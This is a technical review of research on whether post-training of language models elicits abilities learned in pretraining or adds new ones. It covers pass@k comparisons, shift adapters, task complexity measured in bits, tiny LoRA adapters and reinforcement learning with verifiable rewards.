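For a given β, the formula also limits how much training can reweight answers. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.1, training can multiply the odds of a correct answer by at most exp(10), or about 22,000. An answer that started at one in a billion would reach about one in 45,000. A smaller β raises the limit. With no penalty there is no limit, because the ideal solution then puts all its probability on the answers with the highest reward, however unlikely they were at first.

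Fitting the formula is also not enough to show that a change was elicitation. Li and Liu note that instruction tuning fits it too. For any set of example responses, one can define a reward, β · log(p(y) / π₀(y)), for which the best possible model reproduces the probabilities p of those examples exactly. The same construction works for any change in a model's behavior, as long as the original model gave every response some probability. All tuning is "only reweighting" in this formal sense, but that is no more informative than saying that the original model could have produced any response.

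In practice, reinforcement learning reinforces only the answers that the model generates during training, and an answer with a one-in-a-billion chance will almost certainly never appear. Unlike the formula, real training changes parameters that affect many responses at once, so training on one problem can make the model more likely to succeed on another that it has never solved.

### Potentiality and actuality

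These definitions all rely on what a model writes. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) looked instead at what tuning changes inside the model. They took the terms "potentiality" and "actuality" from Aristotle, who distinguished having a capacity from using it.

In one experiment, researchers froze the model's parameters and trained a "shift adapter", a single list of numbers for each layer that is added to the model's internal activity at every token. These numbers are the same for every question, so only the frozen model can make the answer to one question differ from the answer to another. The researchers compared this with LoRA, a common tuning method that trains small additional matrices and can therefore change the model's activity differently for each input.

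On 17 tests of knowledge, reasoning and classification, 18 models averaged 62.0% before this training, 74.5% with LoRA and 74.6% with the shift adapter. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the shift adapter had about 40,000 trainable parameters and LoRA had 9.2 million. Results were similar for the only three models that had not already been through instruction tuning, which rose from 59.2% to 74.3% with LoRA and 74.8% with the shift adapter. Each shift raised accuracy by 12 points on its own test and left the average on the other 16 almost unchanged.

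This is good evidence that much task-specific tuning switches on processing that the model already had. It doesn't show how much of that processing is reasoning and how much is knowing what kind of answer to give. Accuracy at sorting encyclopedia entries by topic rose from 51.1% to 98.5%, while accuracy on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, rose only from 20.5% to 27.7%. The experiment didn't cover the long training runs that teach models to reason at length.

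Gröger and colleagues then repeated the tuning on versions of OLMo 2 7B saved during pretraining. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, tuning raised average accuracy on the 17 tests only from 34% to about 40%. After 3.9 trillion tokens, the same procedure raised it from 56% to 72%. On science questions, even the tuned model did no better than always giving the most common answer until pretraining had passed 105 billion tokens. Tuning improved accuracy far more after more pretraining, as we would expect if it draws on abilities the model gained in pretraining.

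Another result from the same model is evidence against treating quick learning as proof of an existing ability. The researchers used a later, tuned version of OLMo 2 to answer 160 questions in each of 42 non-Latin scripts, such as Thai and Bengali, and trained earlier versions to do the same. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, the model could be trained to use 40 to 42 of the scripts with LoRA, but only 7 or 8 with the shift adapter. After 105 billion tokens, it could be trained to use 38 to 41 with the shift adapter.

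To see what LoRA was doing, they kept only the part of its effect that was the same for every input. In the earlier version of the model, this part alone produced none of the scripts, and in the later version it produced 37 to 40. They infer that LoRA added something the earlier version lacked, but activated a capacity that the later version had already gained from further pretraining. If so, the same 160 examples can either add an ability or activate an existing one, depending on the model. The test was lenient, though, because it checked the script and screened out repetitive text but did not check whether the answers were correct.

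An ability that a constant shift can't bring out may still have been in the base model. Examples in a prompt don't change a model's parameters, but their effect inside it varies a good deal with the input. On four of the tests, the constant part of that effect preserved only 42% of the gain from the examples, compared with 83% for LoRA. Some existing abilities may therefore need different adjustments for different questions.

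In a further experiment, researchers tried to predict which rules a model could learn this way. They made up six rules that assign one of three answers to a list of invented words. Before training any adapter, they checked whether a simple linear formula could get the right answer from the model's internal activity. The formula worked for rules based on the first letter or the number of words, and the shift adapter learned those rules. For the number of vowels, counted in threes, both the formula and the shift adapter stayed close to the 33% expected from guessing. The largest LoRA reached 55% and 52% on the two models tested, so tuning seems to have added something in this case. This test doesn't depend on finding a good prompt or choosing a number of attempts, but it has so far been used only on very simple rules.

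### Arbitrary facts, new formats and long proofs

A table of arbitrary facts is the clearest case of new content. Gröger and colleagues assigned an unrelated word to each letter of the alphabet and trained models to reply with the word for the first letter of the input. After training on 8 of the 26 letters, models with a shift adapter gave the right word for 28% of inputs that began with those letters and 0.1% of inputs that began with others. For behaviors such as answering in French or talking like a pirate, by contrast, eight examples gave 59% of the gain that 80 examples gave, on questions the model had never seen. The researchers use this contrast as their test. They say that training has activated a capacity if a constant shift works on new inputs, and has stored content if it works only on the items in the training data.

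Pass@k would give the wrong result here, because a model that had learned the 26 possible words but not which letter each belonged to would still guess the right word at least once in 100 random tries 98% of the time.

Even with arbitrary facts, tuning may draw on an existing skill. The researchers averaged 24 shift adapters, each trained on a different table, to isolate what they had in common. With only this average, models invented an entry 98% of the time. With the stored content of a particular table added, they returned that table's entries 99% of the time. On this view, the models could already look up entries, and tuning only gave them new ones. Prompting gives weaker support for the claim that they already had the lookup skill. When the prompt contained the whole table and four examples, models improved by only about 2 percentage points on this task and a similar one with a letter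 cipher, although they may have failed to work out the task from the examples.

Whether a base model "has" the ability to produce a new output format depends on the sense of "having". A model asked a plain question 1,000 times may never reply with a title, a two-column table and a one-line warning in capitals, so it lacks the ability by default and by repeated sampling. But it might produce the format at once if the prompt describes it or shows an example, because it has seen titles, tables and warnings many times. It seems right to call this elicitation, so a fair use of pass@k has to allow for good prompts as well as many attempts. Producing a format still depends on pretraining. After 9 billion tokens of it, OLMo 2 7B produced only 5 of 20 formats, such as bullet points or answers made up entirely of questions, when given two examples in the prompt.

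The hardest case is a long proof made of easy steps. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time and the steps are independent, it completes a 100-step proof with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises the rate per step to 99%, it completes the proof 37% of the time. A small gain in the reliability of each step therefore takes the whole proof from practically impossible to likely within a few attempts.

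Wang and colleagues tested this with invented systems of algebra, including one based on the moves of a Rubik's cube. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen, Llama and Gemma models only on problems with a single operation, then tested them on problems with two to five. Of the longer problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% became solvable by the 12.5% standard, and models solved these 60% of the time on average. Across models, the success rate on whole problems closely followed the product of the success rates on their steps. Llama and Gemma also got worse at some single operations that they had previously mastered.

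Wang and colleagues conclude that training gave the models new capabilities by strengthening old ones. That is correct by their definition, but the conclusion depends on the limit of 128 attempts. In their example, a model gets each of five steps right 30% of the time, and so solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time. It would have about a 73% chance of failing all 128 attempts, but a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000.

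A checker for individual steps would change the budget much more. A model that gets 90% of steps right could redo each failed step until it passed, finishing the 100-step proof in only about 111 single-step attempts. The proof was therefore already within the model's reach before training if we allow it that checker; otherwise, training created the ability.

The multiplication is also valid only if the model can select the right steps. In Wang and colleagues' problems, the expression shows which operations to perform. Ma and Anand's models had to select which two functions to combine, and training on single functions alone did not teach them to do this. In a real proof, choosing the next step may be the hard part. If so, making each step more reliable would not be enough.

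## How much information post-training adds

We can judge what tuning added by counting a base model's successful attempts, or by measuring how many bits of information we have to add to the model before it does a task well. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that a few hundred bytes can be enough for a large improvement. The implications for post-training are less clear, because a short addition can take a lot of work to find.

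### Task complexity

A task, in their definition, has a set of possible inputs, a probability for each input and a rule for scoring outputs. In grade-school mathematics, the inputs are word problems, and an answer scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score:

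C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

Here T is the task, δ is the target score and P is a program. The program has to contain everything it needs to reach that score. For example, a program that solved 90% of word problems would have to handle English as well as arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long.

In the second version, the program can use a pretrained model's parameters, θ, at no cost:

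C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with θ) ≥ δ }

The first quantity minus the second is the amount of information the model contains about the task. Under the superficial alignment hypothesis, the first is large and the second is small for many useful tasks. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to decide what counts as small, so they report how the score changes with program length. The new version of the hypothesis also answers one objection to the original. Raghavendra and colleagues had found that accuracy keeps rising with more tuning examples, which is consistent with the new version because a higher score can require a longer program.

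No general algorithm can find the shortest program that reaches a given score. But any program that reaches it gives an upper limit on the complexity, so the researchers looked for short ones. They searched only for programs that use a model, so they couldn't calculate how much information the model contains, which also requires a good program that doesn't use it.

### Examples, parameters and prompts in the same unit

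People who consider tuning superficial usually argue that it takes few examples, that it changes few parameters or that a prompt can replace it. Each argument corresponds to a kind of program:

- A program can store examples, tune the model on them and then answer questions. The examples make up most of its length.
- It can store new parameters, usually in the form of a LoRA adapter, at 16 bits or fewer per parameter.
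- It can store a prompt, such as URIAL's, and put it before every question.

The length also includes the Python script, but not the standard libraries that the script uses.

The researchers compressed the examples and prompts with the model itself, using arithmetic coding. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a token with a 50% chance takes one bit and a token with a one-in-a-thousand chance takes about ten. They compressed each batch of examples with the model as tuned up to that point, and later examples took fewer bits as the model learned. Solutions that the base model might have written itself take fewer bits than solutions of a kind it would almost never write.

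Some earlier evidence looks weaker when information is measured in bits. Another team had compressed the changes from tuning to about one bit per parameter, and took this as a sign that tuning adds little information. For SmolLM3, a Hugging Face model with 3 billion parameters, that would be 3 billion bits. The largest set of tuning examples that Vergara-Browne and colleagues used came to only about 30 million bits, so storing the examples takes about a hundredth of the space needed to store the changes they cause.

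### Results before and after post-training

The researchers tested SmolLM3 and two models from the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 family, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Without adaptation, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the word problems in GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. Much of the program was probably code, since the script for a program with a prompt takes 3,704 bits by itself. In translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations.

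Further gains required many more bits. Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with about 1.2 million bits, nearly 300 times as many for another six points, and the longest programs did not do much better. In general, prompts did best among the shortest programs, stored examples at medium lengths, and stored parameters among the longest.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training. With random parameters, Olmo 3 7B never got above 1.1% on GSM8K, whatever program they used. After pretraining, it could reach 67.6%, but only with a program of about 5 million bits. After post-training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits had little effect. Results were similar on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions such as avoiding commas. The researchers conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and that post-training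 makes it reachable with a much shorter program. In a summary for general readers, they add that the results support the intuition that post-training "does not add much new information".

### Problems with this conclusion

Some of the program lengths are probably far too high. SmolLM3's best GSM8K score before post-training, 58.4%, required about 50 billion bits, enough to store a complete copy of the retrained model at 16 bits for each of its 3 billion parameters. But the examples it was retrained on take up at most about 30 million bits. A program that stored those examples and repeated the training should produce the same model at less than a thousandth of the length. So the gap between gigabytes before post-training and about a kilobyte after it partly reflects which programs the researchers tried. The short programs are better evidence, because finding even shorter ones would only strengthen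 the finding that little information is needed after post-training.

The post-training data for SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 also included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, which may be one reason the post-trained models need few extra bits to do well on these tests. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge this, and ran the comparison on translation and one other task to separate out the effect of this overlap. But even without the overlap, a short program after post-training isn't evidence that post-training added little. The drop on GSM8K from 5 million bits to 10,000 could be a rough measure of what it added. Five million bits is tiny next to the 24 terabytes of text used to pretrain Olmo 3 7B, but this compares a compressed program with uncompressed text.

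Easier access also doesn't explain why the best scores rose. SmolLM3's best score rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K, and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. In principle, a program could also get the pretrained model to 82.8% on GSM8K by storing all the later training data and repeating the training. That program might be enormous, and none of the programs the researchers tried came close to that score.

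The extra 24 points could have several sources. Post-training used 37.5 billion tokens of varied data, while the researchers adapted the pretrained model to GSM8K with a single dataset. Their "pretrained" SmolLM3 also came from the end of the first stage of pretraining, whereas the finished model had gone through mid-training on another 3.2 trillion tokens, 40% as many as in the first stage. If mid-training counts as a late phase of pretraining, some of the gain came from pretraining. The experiment doesn't separate these contributions, so we can't use the higher score to measure what post-training created.

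### What a change to the output layer can do

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* defines "superficial" by where in the model a change happens, not by how much information it takes. At each token, most of a language model's layers produce a list of numbers that represents the text so far. The output layer then multiplies this list by a matrix to score every possible next token. Chen and colleagues changed only that matrix, training it to make a base model's predictions match those of its tuned version. They argue that this can change the model's style but not how it works out the relationships between tokens.

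They tested Llama 2 base models against the chat versions:

| Test | Size | Base model | With a new output layer | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses (lower is better) | 7B | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| | 13B | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| TruthfulQA (true and informative answers) | 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| | 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| GSM8K | 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| | 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |

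The new output layer reproduced all of the safety improvement, but on average only 78% of the gain on TruthfulQA and 58% of the gain in mathematics. On a problem about the total cost of some pastries, the base model added up three prices and ignored the quantities. With the new output layer, it began with "To find the total cost", as the chat model did, and correctly worked out subtotals of $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894 instead of $694. Chen and colleagues conclude that tuning also improves a model's ability to reason and use context.

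Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried the same approach on Olmo 3 7B, but it produced neither short programs nor high accuracy. An output layer is large, with about 131 million parameters in Llama 2 7B, one for each pairing of 32,000 tokens with 4,096 internal numbers. The researchers also see no reason to call knowledge superficial only if a single layer can extract it.

This objection seems right. A prompt affects every layer of a model, but nobody would say that it teaches the model to add. The mistake with the pastries shows only that a new output layer didn't make the model's arithmetic reliable, not that the base model was unable to add three numbers. The experiment still suggests that more than half of the improvement in mathematics came from changes in how the model chose its words.

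### Adapting a model with 13 parameters

Other researchers have tried to find out how small a useful change inside the model can be. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced a method called TinyLoRA, which changes a weight matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vₙPₙ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from a standard decomposition of W, and the P matrices are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vₙ. Many of the model's matrices can share these numbers, so the whole model can have as few as one trained number.

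Reinforcement learning raised the GSM8K score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% by training only 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes, as much as 26 letters of plain text. Training 120 parameters raised the score to 95%. Instruction tuning was much less effective at this size, reaching 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because instruction tuning trains a model to reproduce every detail of an example, including the many that don't affect whether the answer is right, while a reward depends only on the details that do.

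Grade-school mathematics can't fit into 26 bytes, so the model must already have known nearly everything it needed. Morris and colleagues suggest that only its style may have had to change, perhaps towards longer answers. But the model had already been through post-training, so the result doesn't tell us whether the knowledge came from there or from pretraining. The size of the gain also depends on the starting score. In another set of experiments, the paper uses a published GSM8K score of 88.2% as the same model's starting score, and training 13 parameters raised this only to 91.8%.

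Harder tests left more room to improve. Across six sets of mathematics problems, including GSM8K and the 2024 AIME, the average score rose from 40.3% to 50.1% when training could change 13 parameters, and to 55.2% when it could change all 7.6 billion. Training 13 parameters gave about two-thirds of the full gain. Larger Qwen2.5 models needed fewer trained parameters to get close to their best scores, as we would expect if they had learned more in pretraining. Qwen models also needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models, possibly because their pretraining data included similar problems.

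In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on four models, three of which had not been instruction-tuned. They used reinforcement learning to train only one list of numbers per layer, much like Gröger and colleagues' shift adapter. On GSM8K, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 1.1% to 70.4%, compared with 76.5% when they trained the whole model. The starting score probably understates the base model's ability, because an answer counted only if the model put it in a box in the required notation.

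The paper treats this as evidence that the reasoning skill was already in the base model. This inference depends on the paper's stated working assumption that such lists can only amplify features the model already has. The assumption isn't strictly true, since Gröger and colleagues got a shift adapter to store some arbitrary pairs of letters and words. But storing a few such pairs is much simpler than learning a method for solving word problems, so elicitation is still the more likely explanation for most of the gain.

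Some of these changes are very simple. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) found that the list at the last layer mainly makes the model more likely to begin its answer with a word such as "To" or "Step". Beginning this way can lead a model to work step by step, as with the opening "To find" in the pastry problem.

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, though researchers have begun to apply the methods elsewhere. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (November 2026) uses TinyLoRA to adjust the style in which a robot-control model acts, training at most a few hundred parameters. *Label-free steering* (2026) trains a list of numbers for each layer using a reward based on the model's own responses. It uses no correct answers, so seeing them can't explain any improvement.

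Needing to train only a small number of parameters doesn't by itself show that an ability came from pretraining. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained adapters to memorize random tokens. After one adjustment to the scale of the model's output, an adapter on a network with random parameters stored 3.23 bits per trained parameter, slightly more than the 2.96 bits it stored on a pretrained one. So an adapter can hold new content whether or not the underlying model has learned anything. Better evidence for pretraining's role is that the version of Olmo 3 7B with random parameters failed at GSM8K with every program.

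### The cost of finding a short program

Task complexity measures the length of the final program, but not the work of finding it or running it. For example, the rules of chess and an algorithm that learns by playing against itself fit into a fairly short program, so expert chess has low complexity even without a pretrained model. But the program still has to go through a huge number of games before it plays well.

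Reinforcement learning on checkable problems has the same character. If a model solves a problem with probability p, learning whether one answer is correct provides on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

This is one bit if p is 50%, and only 0.08 bits if p is 1%. *LoRA Without Regret*, a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, uses the limit of one bit per answer to estimate how much a model can learn from its rewards. In the company's experiment, the model wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 problems, so the rewards supplied at most about 320,000 bits. DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote 5.3 million answers, so it received at most 5.3 million bits. These low limits help explain why, in reinforcement learning, training the smallest ordinary LoRA adapter, with 3 million parameters, worked as well as training all of Llama 3.1 8B.

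Learning those few bits takes a lot of computation. The blog post *bits per sample* defines training efficiency as samples per unit of computation times bits per sample. Reinforcement learning is low on both, because a model may have to write tens of thousands of tokens to get one reward, and that reward carries little information for most of training.

The limit of one bit also depends on the model producing the right answer. Tan and colleagues hid random two-digit codes among their training examples and trained the same adapter with either instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. Instruction tuning stored 92% of the information in the codes. Reinforcement learning stored none of it, because the model almost never guessed a code and so almost never earned a reward. When the task was adding three-digit numbers, which the model could mostly do already, both methods reached about 94% to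 96% accuracy. Instruction tuning stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 examples, and reinforcement learning stored about 57. We would therefore expect reinforcement learning to store little information if it mostly strengthens what a model already produces.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, provide the best evidence that a short program can be hard to find. They first used reinforcement learning to train a fairly large adapter for Qwen3.5-4B, then trained a TinyLoRA adapter to imitate the result, using feedback from the larger adapter's model on every token. Finally, they rounded each number in the small adapter to one of five values. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the small adapters kept 84% to 97% of the large ones' accuracy at about 1/15,000 of the size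 once compressed.

Training the small adapter directly by reinforcement learning worked less well than using the large adapter as its teacher. In mathematics, rewards were about 10% higher with the teacher for the same number of training steps. The short program existed either way, but the researchers had more success finding it when they trained a larger adapter first and compressed the result.

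Zhu and colleagues wanted small adapters because these come with a mathematical guarantee. An update of C bits can't memorize the answers to a much larger set of problems, so if it does well on m training problems, it should do nearly as well on new ones of the same kind. Leaving out some smaller terms, accuracy on new problems is very unlikely to be lower than accuracy on the training problems by more than

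√(C · ln 2 / 2m)

For an update of 6,000 bits and a dataset of 456,285 mathematics problems, this is about 7 percentage points. In all four areas, the guaranteed accuracy was higher than the base model's measured accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues say that their training "endows the base model with new capabilities", while Vergara-Browne and colleagues treat short programs as evidence that the capabilities were mostly there already. The guarantee fits both readings, because it shows that the improvement carries over to new problems but not whether the base model could have solved those problems in a practical number of attempts.

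## Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks as the sharpest test

The direct way to find out whether a base model could already solve a problem is to let it try many times. This only works if the answers can be checked, as they can in mathematics and code. A confident tone or a tidy list can raise a model's win rate, but it doesn't affect whether the answers are correct.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also gives the model little outside information, because the reward only indicates which of the model's own attempts succeeded. If the trained model solves problems it could not solve before, the improvement must have come through those attempts.

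A higher score on a checkable task can still partly reflect better formatting, because the checker has to find the answer. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that had already been post-trained. Their strict grading counted a correct answer only if it was inside the required tags, while their lenient grading ignored the tags. A short training run raised strict accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5%, but lenient accuracy changed much less. They got a similar result, 19.2%, without reinforcement learning, by strengthening a few patterns of internal activity linked to features such as step breaks and answer delimiters.

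### One attempt compared with hundreds

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared true base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions of the same models that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning but no instruction tuning. They measured pass@k on six sets of problems, from grade-school exercises to the AIME.

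With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better, in some cases by nearly 30 points. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every problem set. On the Minerva set, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

Training can make a model much more accurate on a single attempt and yet reduce the number of problems it can solve over many attempts. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on any one attempt. It will solve half a problem on average if it tries each once, but almost certainly all ten if it tries each 128 times. If training raises the chance to 90% on seven of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other three, the model will solve about six problems when it tries each once, but never more than seven however many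 times it tries. Yue and colleagues observed this trade-off during training, as pass@1 rose and pass@256 fell.

Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On grade-school problems that a model got right less than 5% of the time, the base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These are small samples, but guessing doesn't seem to explain the result. The researchers also gave the base models only the prompt used in training, without worked examples, which probably understated their ability.

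The results were similar in programming and in reasoning about images, but the starting models there had already been post-trained. One was a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Those comparisons therefore show what reinforcement learning adds to earlier tuning rather than to pretraining alone.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what current reinforcement learning can achieve. All six training algorithms they compared fell well short of that limit, with the trained models' pass@1 remaining far below the base model's pass@256. They suggest that longer training, better exploration and interaction with an environment over many turns might achieve more. Their paper was a runner-up for best paper at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, and much of the later work responds to it.

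### Problems that a model solves only after training

Du and colleagues found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model with a lot of mathematics in its pretraining, got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. They then gave the original model 64 attempts at each problem, and it solved all 29. On average, it succeeded in 23.5% of single attempts and solved 91% of the problems within 16 attempts.

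All 29 gains were therefore elicitation by any reasonable standard. But these problems were not especially hard for the base model. The researchers chose them because the base model's most probable answer was wrong, and a model can fail that way on a problem it often solves when its tokens are sampled. GSM8K is also easier than the competition problems where one might expect new abilities to appear.

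Verma (2026) takes the same side in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a handbook based on training runs on one or a few GPUs. One chapter is titled "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand".

"Sharpening" can mean two things, though, and Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested them separately in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They used reinforcement learning to raise Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%, then tried to get the same gain from the base model without training it.

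The first method, power sampling, favors whole answers to which the base model already assigns high probability. If p(y) is the probability of an answer y, the method is designed to sample in proportion to p(y)⁴. It gave no consistent improvement on the AIME. On MATH-500, an easier set of 500 problems, it raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning reached 84.4%.

This doesn't mean that reinforcement learning created the ability, because power sampling doesn't use information about which answers are correct. If a model writes a particular wrong solution twice as often as a right one, raising both probabilities to the fourth power makes the wrong one 16 times as likely as the right one. Reinforcement learning also uses what the model can already produce, but its reward for correct answers makes the right solution more likely relative to the wrong one.

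Next, the researchers let the trained model choose the next token in the roughly 4% of cases where the two models' top choices differed. The base model wrote the rest. Accuracy rose to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training. The Qwen Pilot Team's similar experiment had already shown that a few tokens can matter this much. Zhang and colleagues then asked which tokens these were.

The trained model nearly always opened with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its accuracy to 13.2%, about a third of the full gain. Using the trained model's choices at later positions added another 5.2 points. Using the base model's own top choice at those positions brought accuracy to only 14.7%, so the benefit depended on which tokens were chosen, not just on removing randomness. Simple rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce the benefit either.

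Training had thus taught the model to make some useful decisions at certain points in a solution. The base model would not usually have made these decisions, but it could continue from them. This fits elicitation better than a wholly new method of reasoning, though it is a more substantial change than learning a format.

In the same study, the trained model solved 40% of the AIME problems within 16 attempts, and the base model solved 30%. Yue and colleagues often saw the base model catch up only after more attempts, so someone who looked only at the first 16 might conclude too soon that training had made new problems solvable.

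### Agents that search for information

Much of the evidence that reinforcement learning creates new ability comes from agents, which can take several actions that depend on one another in a single attempt. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave a model a search tool and measured PASS@(k,T), the chance of at least one success in k attempts with up to T rounds of tool use each. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the agent must search for the director's name and then for that person's nationality. If each attempt allows only one search, more attempts won't help unless the model already knows or guesses the answer.

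The starting model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training. The researchers trained one copy by reinforcement learning on 200 questions and another by instruction tuning on expert solutions to the same questions. These are the numbers of test problems, out of 100 of each kind, that each model solved at least once in 64 attempts:

| Task | Starting model | Instruction tuning | Reinforcement learning |
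|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, with no search tool | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Questions needing two separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Questions where the second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the last kind of question, the starting model scored 36.3% with one attempt, against 33.5% for the model trained by reinforcement learning. The trained model overtook it at around four attempts, and its lead grew to four points at 64 attempts. This is the opposite of the pattern in mathematics, and Zhai and colleagues take it as evidence that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do.

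The evidence is thin. The trained model solved five questions that the starting model had failed and failed one that it had solved. If each of those six changes were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would happen about 22% of the time. The instruction-tuned copy solved five more mathematics problems without training on any mathematics, so differences of this size can easily arise by chance.

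Greater variety in the trained model's attempts could also explain the pattern. It tried an average of 45.5 different sequences of searches per question, compared with 40.1 for the starting model. More varied attempts can solve more problems even if each one is slightly less likely to work. Zhai and colleagues describe the mechanism as reweighting strategies that the starting model already had. By their definition, solving the five questions counts as a new ability, but a model with a 2% chance of solving a question on each attempt would fail all 64 attempts more than a quarter of the time.

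Databricks' *KARL* (2026) reports a much larger effect. The company's researchers trained agents to search large collections of documents, starting from GLM 4.5 Air, which its developer had already post-trained. In one experiment, the agent's average score for writing reports on biomedical questions rose from 66 to 85 after three rounds of reinforcement learning. The best of two attempts by the trained agent scored higher than the best of 16 by the starting model.

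The paper interprets this as the agent solving, in two attempts, problems that the starting model can't solve in 16. But each report is scored on how many facts it covers from a reference answer, about seven per question, rather than as a pass or fail. A higher best score could therefore mean that the agent found facts it couldn't find before, or that it learned to put more of what it found into a single report. In mathematics, base models also often needed far more than 16 attempts to catch up.

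A second experiment used questions with single correct answers. The researchers set aside training questions that GLM 4.5 Air had failed in all 16 attempts, and trained the agent only on questions that it sometimes solved. Afterwards, it could sometimes solve 37% of the set-aside questions. It could probably have solved some of these before training if given more attempts, since a model that solves a question 5% of the time will fail it 16 times in a row 44% of the time. Even so, training on some questions clearly helped with others on which the model had never received a reward.

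Much of this improvement came from better summaries. When a search grew too long, the agent summarized its history and continued. When the trained agent only wrote these summaries and GLM 4.5 Air did the searching, the score on a test of hard searches rose from 0.44 to 0.54. The trained agent scored 0.57 when it did both. GLM 4.5 Air could evidently do most of the searching already, but poor summaries had limited its score. On long tasks, making one component more reliable can bring many new answers within a practical budget.

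### Curriculum and prolonged training

Ordinary reinforcement learning gets stuck on the hardest problems because of how it turns rewards into changes to the model. In a common algorithm called GRPO, the model writes a group of G answers to each problem, and each answer gets an "advantage":

A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Here r is the answer's own reward, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely. If all the answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, so a group is useful only if it contains both successes and failures. The chance of that is

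1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

where p is the chance of success per attempt. With groups of eight, this is 99% if p is 50%, 7.7% if p is 1%, and 0.08% if p is one in 10,000.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to make such problems solvable for the model. They sampled 256 answers to each training problem to find the problems that the model rarely or never solved. They then had a teacher model write solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems, and tuned the model on those solutions before continuing with reinforcement learning. They repeated the process three times.

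Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points across five starting models and three mathematics tests, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Only one of the five models, Qwen2.5-7B, was a pure base model. Its pass@256 rose from 40.0% to 52.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 26.7% to 45.6% on the 2025 AIME. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it was 26.7% on both tests.

Across all five models, the researchers counted 538 cases in which the starting model failed all 256 attempts at a test problem. The trained models could solve 226 of these, but unsolved cases fell only to 350 because the trained models failed on 38 that the starting models had solved. These counts don't quite agree with the other results. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the researchers counted 86 unsolved problems, but the reported percentages imply 53.

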